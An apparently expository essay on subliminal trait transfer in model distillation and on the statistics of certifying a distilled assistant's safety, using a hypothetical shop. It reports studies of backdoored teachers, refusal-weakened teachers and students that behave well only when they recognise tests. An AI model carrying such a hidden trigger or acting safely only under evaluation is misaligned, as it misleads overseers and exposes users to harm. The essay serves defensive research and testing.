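### Where the signal is

Most of the owl experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the teacher was only given a prompt and its weights didn't change, so $\Delta$ was zero. (Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with teachers they had fine-tuned to have a favourite.) Several groups have therefore looked for a more direct account of how a preference gets into a list of numbers.

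Zur and colleagues proposed that a model's tokens become entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and training on "087" then raises "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer survived when they left entangled tokens out. They traced it to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different favourites would choose different next tokens. Masking these tokens during training mostly removed the effect. This fits the theorem well, since the student can learn about the teacher's trait only where the trait changes the teacher's output. It also suggests why altering the data works as a defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal.

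*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains what the student learns from those positions. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues found that the owl-style prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar one. When they removed the vector from a prompted teacher while it wrote the training numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they cancelled the change along the student's vector after training, the student lost over half of its preference.

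Steering the original model also helped predict which traits would pass to the student. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred tended to be those that a steering vector could induce in the original model, and the four that steering never induced didn't transfer at all. A vector that makes one model prefer owls also changes which numbers that model chooses, but it would change another model's choices differently. That would explain why the student needs the same base model as the teacher.

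The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but that method did not transmit the preference in these language models. It reached a similarly low training loss, but a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and outweighed the small component along the vector. The transfer needed an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Blank and colleagues mention that other researchers got plain gradient descent to work after tuning its settings, a result that Blank's team could not reproduce.

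### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments on open models used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. Instead of adjusting a large weight matrix $W_0$ directly, LoRA keeps it fixed and learns an addition made from two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 addition to it has 65,536 adjustable numbers.

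Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that this restriction causes the effect. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and high ranks, and absent when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also got no transfer from full fine-tuning in any of three models. The reason may be that a student with few adjustable parameters has to imitate the teacher's digits through one broad change that also affects its animal preferences, while a student with more can adjust the digits alone.

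The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. The table shows the percentage of the time that Qwen2.5-7B named a wolf after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The baseline is 8.9%.

| Prompt in training | Prompt when asked | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen's default | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
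| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Qwen's default | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

At rank 8, the same student named a wolf 98% of the time under one prompt and less than 1% of the time under another. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to what the student computes at a few familiar tokens, such as the word "Qwen" in the default prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and unstable. That would do little to protect the shop, which would probably use the same system prompt in training and in service, so customers would see the trait.

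The claim that full fine-tuning removes the effect now has a counterexample. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats, then used the students to interpret an image generator's text prompts. For the prompt "My favorite animal.", students trained with LoRA raised the share of cat pictures by 9.9 percentage points over the original model, and fully fine-tuned students raised it by 21.4 points (95% interval 12.5 to 30.2). Among LoRA students, the log probability of naming the trait rose nearly as much at rank 256 as at rank 8.

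The studies differ in several ways that could matter. Amjith and colleagues used a newer Qwen model and 100,000 training examples instead of 10,000, and their measures can detect shifts too small to change a model's usual answers. Their test of full fine-tuning covered only two students, one animal and one prompt. Still, LoRA can't be the whole cause, because the digit-reading networks didn't use it. A reasonable reading is that LoRA makes the effect in language models larger and easier to produce, while full fine-tuning makes it less reliable but still possible.

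To find out what exactly passes to the student, Amjith and colleagues also trained students of teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of their answers, nearly as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students almost never named a cat, and the third named one in 60% of its answers. The teacher's attitude made more difference for other traits. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

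The shop's owners want the student to inherit the teacher's refusal to help with poisonous gas. If safety traits transfer the way the cat trait did, the student could instead inherit only a heightened interest in the subject, which would be worse than inheriting nothing. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

Amjith and colleagues found a way to detect such traits without the training data. For each of 12,688 English words, they measured how strongly the student's LoRA update pushes its activations towards that word. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The method did worse when the teacher's trait was hatred of something. The top word was then usually "disgusting" or similar, and the hated thing was often missing from the top of the list. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* describes a training penalty that suppressed the transfer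 of a targeted trait and preserved performance on the main task, though a developer would have to know which trait to target.

### Teachers with weakened refusals

Favourite animals are a convenient test, but a developer is more likely to worry about a teacher whose safety training has weakened. In many chat models, one direction in the internal activations largely controls refusal, and subtracting some of it makes the model refuse less. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) did this at several strengths to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had each weakened model answer up to 1,000 harmless questions. They then used a form of LoRA to train an unmodified copy of the original model on the answers, and gave that copy 100 harmful requests.

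The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Strength of weakening | Llama-2 teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues summarise each pair with a transfer ratio. It divides the rise in the student's rate, compared with the student of the unweakened teacher, by the rise in the teacher's own rate. For Qwen at the greatest strength, the ratio was $(60-6)/(92-4)$, or 0.61, so the student took on about three-fifths of the damage. For Llama at the same strength, it was 0.32. The student of a Llama teacher helped with only 5 of the 100 harmful requests when the teacher helped with 45, but with 25 when the teacher helped with 94.

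The researchers interpret this as a threshold in Llama and a steady increase in Qwen. Each setting had only one student and 100 requests, so the details are uncertain. For example, Qwen's rise from 6 to 12 could easily be chance, though the rises to 25 and above are too large to be.

It is less clear whether the transfer was subliminal. The questions were harmless, but the answers were ordinary prose, and a model with weakened refusals may answer even harmless questions differently, perhaps with fewer warnings and more readiness to comply. A student could learn that style from the visible text. König and colleagues also note that they didn't compare the refusal direction with random directions of similar size, so any disturbance of the teacher might produce some of the effect. Either way, the shop's owners would have found nothing harmful by searching the transfer set, and the student would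 still have become less safe.

The experiment had no teachers with strengthened refusals, so its results don't establish that caution passes through harmless text as readily as a lack of caution does. If it does, a developer could use the effect deliberately.

### Benchmark knowledge and backdoors

Some properties of a model, such as a preference or a general readiness to refuse, affect much of what it writes, while others show up only on particular inputs. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared how both kinds pass from teacher to student through four channels. The student trained on either number lists or answers to ordinary questions, and it received either the teacher's text or the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. Each transfer set had 3,000 examples.

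Some teachers had trained on questions from a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The benchmark was either GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, or ARC-Challenge, which has school-level ones. Other teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, and each had one student of its own size and one smaller student. The table averages results over the four students. The first two columns of figures show the gain in percentage points over the untrained student, and the last shows how often students refused when the most transferable of four triggers was present.

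| Channel | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | Triggered refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text only | +3.2 | +2.4 | 1.1 |
| Numbers, probabilities | +1.9 | +1.9 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary answers, text only | +4.8 | +3.2 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary answers, probabilities | +4.8 | +2.5 | 57.5 |

On average, benchmark knowledge passed through all four channels, even lists of numbers. A student that gained this knowledge would score better on the benchmark without having trained on any of its questions, so the score could overstate the student's ability.

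The GPQA evidence for transfer through numbers is thin. The test version has 198 questions, so a gain of 3.2 points is about six more correct answers. Mansurov and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B on numbers from a teacher that had never trained on the benchmark. That student gained 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the student of the benchmark-trained teacher, a difference of three questions. The ARC-Challenge evidence is much better. Training on the benchmark-trained teacher's numbers raised Qwen3-0.6B from 50.0% to 56.3%, while training on the other teacher's numbers lowered it to 47.4%. Gemma students gained little on ARC-Challenge through any channel. The researchers suggest that the Gemma models were already too good to improve much, but the Gemma teacher also had no gain to pass on, since its score went from 89.4% before benchmark training to 88.6% after.

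Qwen3-0.6B picked up benchmark knowledge from its teacher through lists of numbers, even though the teacher is larger and so can't have the same weights. This is hard to reconcile with Cloud and colleagues' finding that the transfer needs a shared base model. The two Qwen models may be more alike than most pairs, because Qwen's developers use distillation to improve their smaller models. But most of these results come from a single training run, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on them.

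The results for the backdoor were different. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Across all four triggers, students trained on the teacher's text refused 1.7%, slightly less than untrained models, while students trained on its probabilities refused 20.5%. With ordinary questions and the most transferable trigger, the latter rate reached 85.5% for Gemma-4B, even though its transfer set contained no examples of triggered refusals.

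A small calculation suggests why the teacher's probabilities carry so much more than its written replies. Suppose the backdoored teacher begins a refusal on an ordinary question with probability 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 for a normal model. Such a refusal will most likely never occur in 3,000 written replies. But a student that matches the teacher's probabilities gets the raised probability in all 3,000 examples, and can then learn which features of a question raise it further.

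The students learned to refuse, but not in the teachers' exact words. The teachers refused with one fixed sentence, which no student reproduced exactly, so a search for that sentence would have found no refusals, even from the student that refused 85.5% of the time. Mansurov and colleagues used a judge model to recognise refusals that were worded differently, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50.

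Training on text alone doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Mansurov and colleagues describe a study by De Muri and colleagues (2025), which found that most ordinary backdoors don't survive sequence distillation because the student rarely sees anything related to the trigger. The same study showed that an attacker who plans for distillation can design a backdoor that survives it. The most transferable trigger in the four-channel study followed that design, but even it passed to the student only through probabilities. The two studies' results may differ because of the data or the training. Amjith and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which backdoors transferred subliminally.

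These results matter for good behaviour too, because a teacher's special care in rare situations, like a backdoor, appears only on certain inputs. Suppose the teacher has learned to notice when a sixty-message conversation is drifting towards poisonous gas. If the transfer set has no such conversations, a student trained on the teacher's text may inherit as little of that caution as Mansurov and colleagues' student models inherited of the backdoor. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities would make it more likely to acquire the caution, but equally more likely to acquire any backdoor.

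### Leaving a bad trait behind

If hidden traits pass mostly between models that share starting weights, a developer can try to remove one by giving the student different starting weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) does this with dangerous knowledge. Developers sometimes use a method called unlearning to train a model to stop using a capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Unlearning often only suppresses the capability, and a little further training brings it back. The paper distilled such a model into a student with random starting weights. The student learned the teacher's ordinary behaviour but not the suppressed capability, and it was much harder to retrain to have that capability.

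A randomly initialised student can learn only from the teacher's outputs, and a suppressed capability doesn't appear in them. A student that started as a copy of the teacher would already have the capability. The drawback of starting with random weights is that the student has to learn language from scratch, which takes far more than 200,000 replies about cleaning products.

The experiments suggest that distillation is likely to shed a bad trait when the student starts from weights that are unrelated to the teacher's and don't already have the trait, and when the teacher's replies don't express it, even in tone. The student should also train on written text rather than the teacher's output probabilities, which reveal more about what the teacher would do in other circumstances. Distillation would be most valuable with a teacher that has a harmful aim but behaves well throughout the transfer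 set, because the student might learn the good behaviour without the aim. No experiment described here has tested such a teacher, and a student that starts as a copy of it could well inherit both.

Each of these conditions also makes it harder for the student to inherit good behaviour that the transfer set doesn't show. The shop's student is smaller than its teacher and has a different starting point. If the teacher has a hidden fault that never affects its replies about stains and refunds, the student will probably not acquire it. For the same reason, the owners can't count on the student to learn the teacher's caution in Welsh from replies in English. Any caution the student has in Welsh will have come mostly from its own earlier training.

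## What testing a student can and cannot certify

Training doesn't settle how cautious the shop's student is, so the owners have to test it. Suppose they test it in 3,000 conversations and it never helps anyone make the gas. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and how high it could plausibly be depends on the number of tests.

### What a clean run proves

If the student fails in a share $p$ of conversations, $n$ independent tests all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The owners can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of $p$ that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. As *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) explains, the largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

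$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because none of their patients has been harmed.

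For the shop, 3,000 clean tests put the failure rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 failures over ten million conversations. To certify a rate below one in a million, the owners would need about three million clean tests. One failure in $n$ tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to published safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean run puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate. A model that fails once in 100 prompts would get a clean run only 0.5% of the time, but a model that fails once in 1,000 would get one 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size give good evidence about common failures and very little about rare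 ones. For example, a clean run on AdvBench multiplies the odds that a model fails once in 1,000 prompts rather than once in 2,000 by only 0.77.

Measuring a small failure rate takes even more samples than showing that it is below some limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that it takes about ten million samples to measure a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million.

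### What counts as one test

In the rule of three, $n$ must count independent tests, and it is easy to count too many. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) suggests a complete task, which may take several rounds, as one suitable unit for a language-model service. For the shop, that unit is a conversation. A conversation with sixty messages counts as one test, because each message depends on those before it.

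Test writers often produce many variants of the same request. If the student always treats ten variants alike, 3,000 tests in groups of ten give the owners no more information than 300 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. For weaker dependence, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests carry about as much information as 1,600 independent ones.

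Repeating the same message can reveal harmful replies that a single test misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

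The judge model may have flagged some of these by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of safe requests. But Olmo's much lower figure suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least on its replies. A shop that gets one attempt from each customer should care most about the average rate. The owners can measure this most efficiently by sampling one reply to each of many messages. If customers can retry, the rate for repeated attempts matters too. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that five replies per message can't fully determine the success rate for a hundred attempts, however many messages the owners use.

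Published results often don't make clear what unit a failure rate is based on. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model answered each of 328 prompts five times. The report counted four prompts that drew at least one response worse than a standard refusal, but it didn't count those responses, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported rate of 0% doesn't establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of tests and the rounding rule.

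Testers also have to decide which replies count as failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions: harmful replies only, harmful replies and other non-refusals, or all of these plus gibberish. The shop needs the first, since its student should answer questions about which bottles to keep apart. Judges can also miss failures. If the shop's reviewers catch only 80% of unsafe replies and flag none in 3,000 conversations, the upper limit on the true rate is $3/(0.8 \times 3{,}000)$, or 0.125%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a certification test that estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates.

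### When the tests come from a different source

Everything so far assumes that the tests are drawn at random from the conversations the student will have in deployment. Without some connection between the tests and those conversations, passing every test gives no upper bound on how often the student will fail in deployment.

Benchmark prompts often differ from what users ordinarily write. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. The benchmark prompts had an average textual similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the user messages. Most of the user messages were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

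If the owners know how the sources differ, they can reweight the tests. Suppose 1% of last year's conversations were with hotels, and the owners expect 20% next year. Each hotel test then gets a weight of 20, the density ratio for hotel conversations, and every other test gets a weight of about 0.8. A random sample of 3,000 old conversations contains about 30 with hotels. If one of those is the only failure, the estimated failure rate for next year is 20 in 3,000, or 0.67%.

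If no test fails, the estimate is zero, but with only 30 hotel tests, the failure rate among hotels could still be as high as 9.5%. Hotels alone could therefore add up to 1.9 percentage points to next year's overall failure rate, even though the same results limit last year's rate to 0.1%. The owners would do better to draw 600 of the 3,000 tests from hotels, which would make the weights unnecessary. Weighting also cannot show how often the student fails in Welsh if none of the tests are in Welsh.

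Conformal prediction uses tests to set a cutoff for the next case. Suppose a judge scores 999 test conversations for how dangerous the student's replies are. One more conversation from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it scores higher than all 999 tests is at most one in 1,000. If the owners instead set the cutoff at the 950th lowest test score, the new conversation has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. These probabilities are averages over all the test sets the owners might have drawn. To have 95% confidence about the particular set they drew, the owners need a higher bound, which is why the rule of three gives $3/n$ and not $1/(n+1)$.

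*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) extends the method by weighting each test score in proportion to its density ratio. It weights the new conversation the same way and treats its unknown score as infinitely high. If 999 tests have a total weight of about 999, a new hotel conversation with a weight of 20 has a share of $20/(999+20)$, or about 2%. The method can therefore set a finite cutoff for a 5% error rate, but not for a 1% rate.

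In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee requires that the outcome for any given input follow the same distribution in both sources and that the density ratio be known. The owners can meet the first condition by freezing the student and the scoring rules. They would usually have to estimate the density ratio, and the exact guarantee doesn't cover errors in the estimate. *KMM-CP* (2026) restates the theorem with the further condition that the test source cover every kind of input that occurs in deployment, so the guarantee again excludes Welsh.

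*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the deployment source must also not depend on the test data. The owners would break this condition if they studied the test results and then offered the assistant only to the customer groups that scored best. Researchers have developed versions of the guarantee for some such cases, but these require a model of how the results affect later inputs.

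### Using the teacher as a reference

A developer may want to know only whether distillation raised the failure rate. Testing the teacher and student separately can't show this if neither fails. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that has no failures in 2,000 tests, either before or after fine-tuning. Both versions have low failure rates, but the results don't show which is lower.

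The owners can make failures common enough to compare by choosing harder messages, and they can reduce the noise by giving the same messages to both models. Suppose the results for 3,000 hard messages are as follows:

| | Student safe | Student unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher safe | 2,910 | 30 |
| Teacher unsafe | 12 | 48 |

The student is unsafe on 78 messages and the teacher on 60, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. The messages on which the two models behave alike cancel out, so only the other 42 matter. If $b$ is the number on which only the student is unsafe, and $c$ the number on which only the teacher is, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

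$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b=30$ and $c=12$, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points, so the student is probably less safe than its teacher on messages like these. If the owners had tested each model on a different set of 3,000 messages and found the same rates, the interval would have run from −0.2 to 1.4, and they couldn't have ruled out that the student was at least as safe as the teacher. Kaur calculates that an unpaired comparison like this needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

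If $b$ is zero, the rule of three applies to the pairs. With 3,000 messages, the owners can then be 95% confident that the student's unsafe rate exceeds the teacher's by at most 0.1 percentage points. This guarantee is relative to the teacher and applies to messages from the same source. The owners have to run the teacher on every test message to get it.

The owners can also search for disagreements directly. For each candidate message, both models compute the probability of opening with a refusal, which takes much less work than writing a full reply and having someone judge it. Reviewers then read the replies to the messages with the largest gaps between the two probabilities. The owners can reword those messages, translate them or put them later in a conversation, and repeat the search. The messages don't need to resemble the transfer set, so the search could find the fault in Welsh that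 a random sample of English conversations would miss.

The number of faults found isn't a failure rate, because the search deliberately favours bad messages. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the owners know how reliable the search is. Kaur suggests trying it on a model with a known fault. Suppose the search reports a fault in 90% of bad students and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing then divides the odds that the student is bad by nine. If the search instead reports a fault in 85% of acceptable students, finding nothing divides the odds by only 1.5. A whole search counts as one trial, even if it involves thousands of messages, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. The figures also depend on how well the planted faults represent real ones. A search that reliably finds a student with a trigger word in English may have no chance of finding one that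 fails in Welsh.

### Withholding whole contexts

The owners can test how well their training procedure copes with novel contexts by creating some. In a leave-one-context-out design, they divide their data into contexts, such as languages, product areas or software tools, and do the following for each:

1. They remove every example of that context from the transfer set.
2. They train a student on the rest.
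3. They test that student on the context they removed.

Qin and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test, on six languages missing from their transfer set, using one split instead of a new student for each context. The full design shows which kinds of novelty cause failures. A procedure might pass whenever the owners withhold a language but fail whenever they withhold a tool, and an average over all contexts would hide that.

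For a claim about future contexts, the sample size is the number of contexts tested, not the number of messages. Suppose the owners train ten students, withhold a different context from each, and test each student on 300 messages from its withheld context. If all ten pass, the failure rate across contexts could still be as high as 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three. More messages per context would make each pass more certain but would hardly reduce that bound. To bring it below 5%, the owners would need 59 contexts without a failure, each requiring its own training run.

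Even that assumes future contexts are drawn at random from the same pool as the withheld ones. Results in ten European languages are little evidence of how a student will behave with refund software, and languages as similar as Spanish and Portuguese barely count as independent tests. The owners should also withhold combinations, such as a Welsh conversation that uses the refund software, because a student may handle each alone and fail when they occur together.

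Owners can unknowingly invalidate the results in two ways. First, if they adjust the training until the student passes in every withheld context, those contexts have become part of development, and the owners need new ones for the final test. Second, the student they release will usually have trained on all the contexts, so it isn't one of the students they tested, and the results are evidence about the procedure that produced it.

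### Failures too rare to sample

Nobody can run enough random tests to observe a failure that happens once in a billion conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed extrapolating from near misses. Every message has an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It may be one in a million for one message and one in 10,000 for another, even if every sampled reply to both was safe.

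Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest values in large samples, suggests that for many distributions the top scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of messages. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of messages.

Suppose that one test message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and that one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of messages shrinks $-\ln p$ by the same factor, which here is a third off. The forecast is then:

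| Share of messages at least this risky | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

The researchers tested this on Claude models with machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other response that would give the same help.

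Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment messages come from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method to forecast the probability that a reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 standing in for deployment, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. A line can give too low a forecast if deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that happens to be missing from the test set, even when both sets come from the same source. The shop could have this problem with Welsh messages, because a line through the riskiest English messages contains no information about Welsh ones.

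Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that its worst scores follow the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts, where they used a gentler version of the training, the typical improvement was only about threefold for the one model they describe in detail. The training needs examples of the rare kinds of input, so it presumably can't correct for a kind that nobody has collected.

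Another approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects for the increase. Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, sampled replies from that version, and weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies 10% of the time, so about 50 of 500 samples are harmful. If the original model was on average a thousandth as likely to write them, its estimated rate of harmful replies is $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would most likely contain no harmful ones. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can underestimate the rate if the original model writes some kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version hardly ever writes.

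Each such estimate applies to one wording of one request, and the researchers found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. ALE also studies one prompt at a time, but it is designed to compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. It makes failures more frequent by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the logits, measures how often they occur, and uses the result to estimate the original rates. The shop could use it to check whether distillation had made its student less safe than the original off-the-shelf model.

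An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice on random inputs. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers. The researchers used about four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

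One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token and used importance sampling to correct for the search. Another group fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated to activations that would produce the token, without needing to find such an input. Both beat random sampling, and the search methods did best. But the scoring first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

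In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) dropped that adjustment on the same small models. The searches often failed to find any suitable input for the rarest tokens, so their estimates fell to zero, while the best of the earlier extrapolation methods tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of less rare steps, just as a one-in-a-billion chance is nine successive one-in-ten chances. Its estimates centred more closely on the truth but varied more from token to token. When the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, the older method scored better because it tended to overestimate. The shop also has reason to weigh underestimates more heavily, because they could let an unsafe student into service, while overestimates lead to extra testing.

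These methods help owners decide where to look and how worried to be, but they don't yet provide a 95% limit that holds for a full-sized student across whole conversations.

### Attackers, test recognition and inherited answers

A low average failure rate gives little protection against attackers, who can look for a message that works and keep using it. Even an attacker who only repeats a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

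The owners can make a claim about attackers by treating a whole attack as one test. They might hire ten teams, each with a week and the same access as a customer. If all ten fail and the teams worked independently, the owners can say with 95% confidence that another team of the same kind would have at most a 26% chance of succeeding. That is a much weaker bound than one in 10,000, and it doesn't cover an attacker with more time or a new technique.

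A student that recognises tests may behave well only when it detects one. A safe student and a student that is careful only in tests would both produce a clean run, so no number of clean tests can change the odds between them. Kaur makes a similar point about models that adopt a single strategy once they infer that they are being tested. A student could learn this behaviour without any strategy of its own, from a teacher that is more careful with prompts that look like a benchmark. If most of the dangerous requests in the transfer set came from benchmarks, the student would mainly have learned to refuse benchmark-style requests.

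The best protection is to sample unmarked conversations from live service, because they contain no signs of a test for the student to recognise. The owners can also train a simple classifier to tell their written tests from real messages. If it succeeds, the student could probably tell them apart too. Neither measure would reveal a student that will misbehave only after a date or trigger that hasn't yet occurred. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a very broad source of inputs that gives at least a tiny probability to anything that could occur in deployment, then estimating the probability that an input drawn from it causes a catastrophe. Existing methods are far from able to do this.

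Mansurov and colleagues found that benchmark knowledge can pass from teacher to student even when the transfer set contains none of the benchmark's questions. This can also inflate a student's results, and checking the transfer set for copied questions isn't enough to rule it out. The owners can write new tests after both models have finished training and keep them private. They can also reword public questions, because a student that refuses the original but answers the reworded version has learned to refuse that question without learning the rule behind it.

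### A test plan for the shop

The owners want to claim that the student gives unsafe help with poisonous gas in at most one English conversation in 10,000. Before testing, they freeze the student, its system prompt and its software, write down what counts as unsafe help, and decide how many tests to run.

The main test is a trial in live service. The student handles randomly chosen English conversations, and a reviewer reads each reply before the customer receives it. If reviewers caught every failure, the owners would need about 30,000 clean conversations. The owners check the reviewers by planting unsafe replies among the real ones. They plan on a catch rate of at least 90%, which raises the number of conversations needed to 33,300. At one minute per conversation, the reading would take about 555 hours.

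If one conversation fails, the owners can claim only a limit of about one in 6,300. If they retrain the student to fix the fault, it is a new model and needs a new run. They can't keep retraining and testing until a run comes out clean, because a student that fails exactly once in 10,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing each run and a better than even chance of passing at least one of fourteen runs. The owners therefore have to limit the number of runs in advance and require more clean conversations in each.

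Besides the trial, they give 3,000 hard English messages to both teacher and student, hire ten teams to attack the student, search for disagreements in Welsh and other languages, and train ten more students, each with one context withheld. They correct any serious fault before the trial starts, so that it tests the student they intend to release.

Suppose the first trial is clean, the paired results are those in the table above, all ten attacks fail, and all ten withheld contexts pass. The owners can then make this claim:

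> With 95% confidence, the student gives unsafe help with poisonous gas at most once per 10,000 English conversations from the same source as the trial. This limit holds only if the student, its prompt and its software are unchanged and the reviewers catch at least nine in ten cases of such help. On hard English messages like those in the paired test, the student's unsafe rate is between 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points higher than the teacher's, also with 95% confidence.

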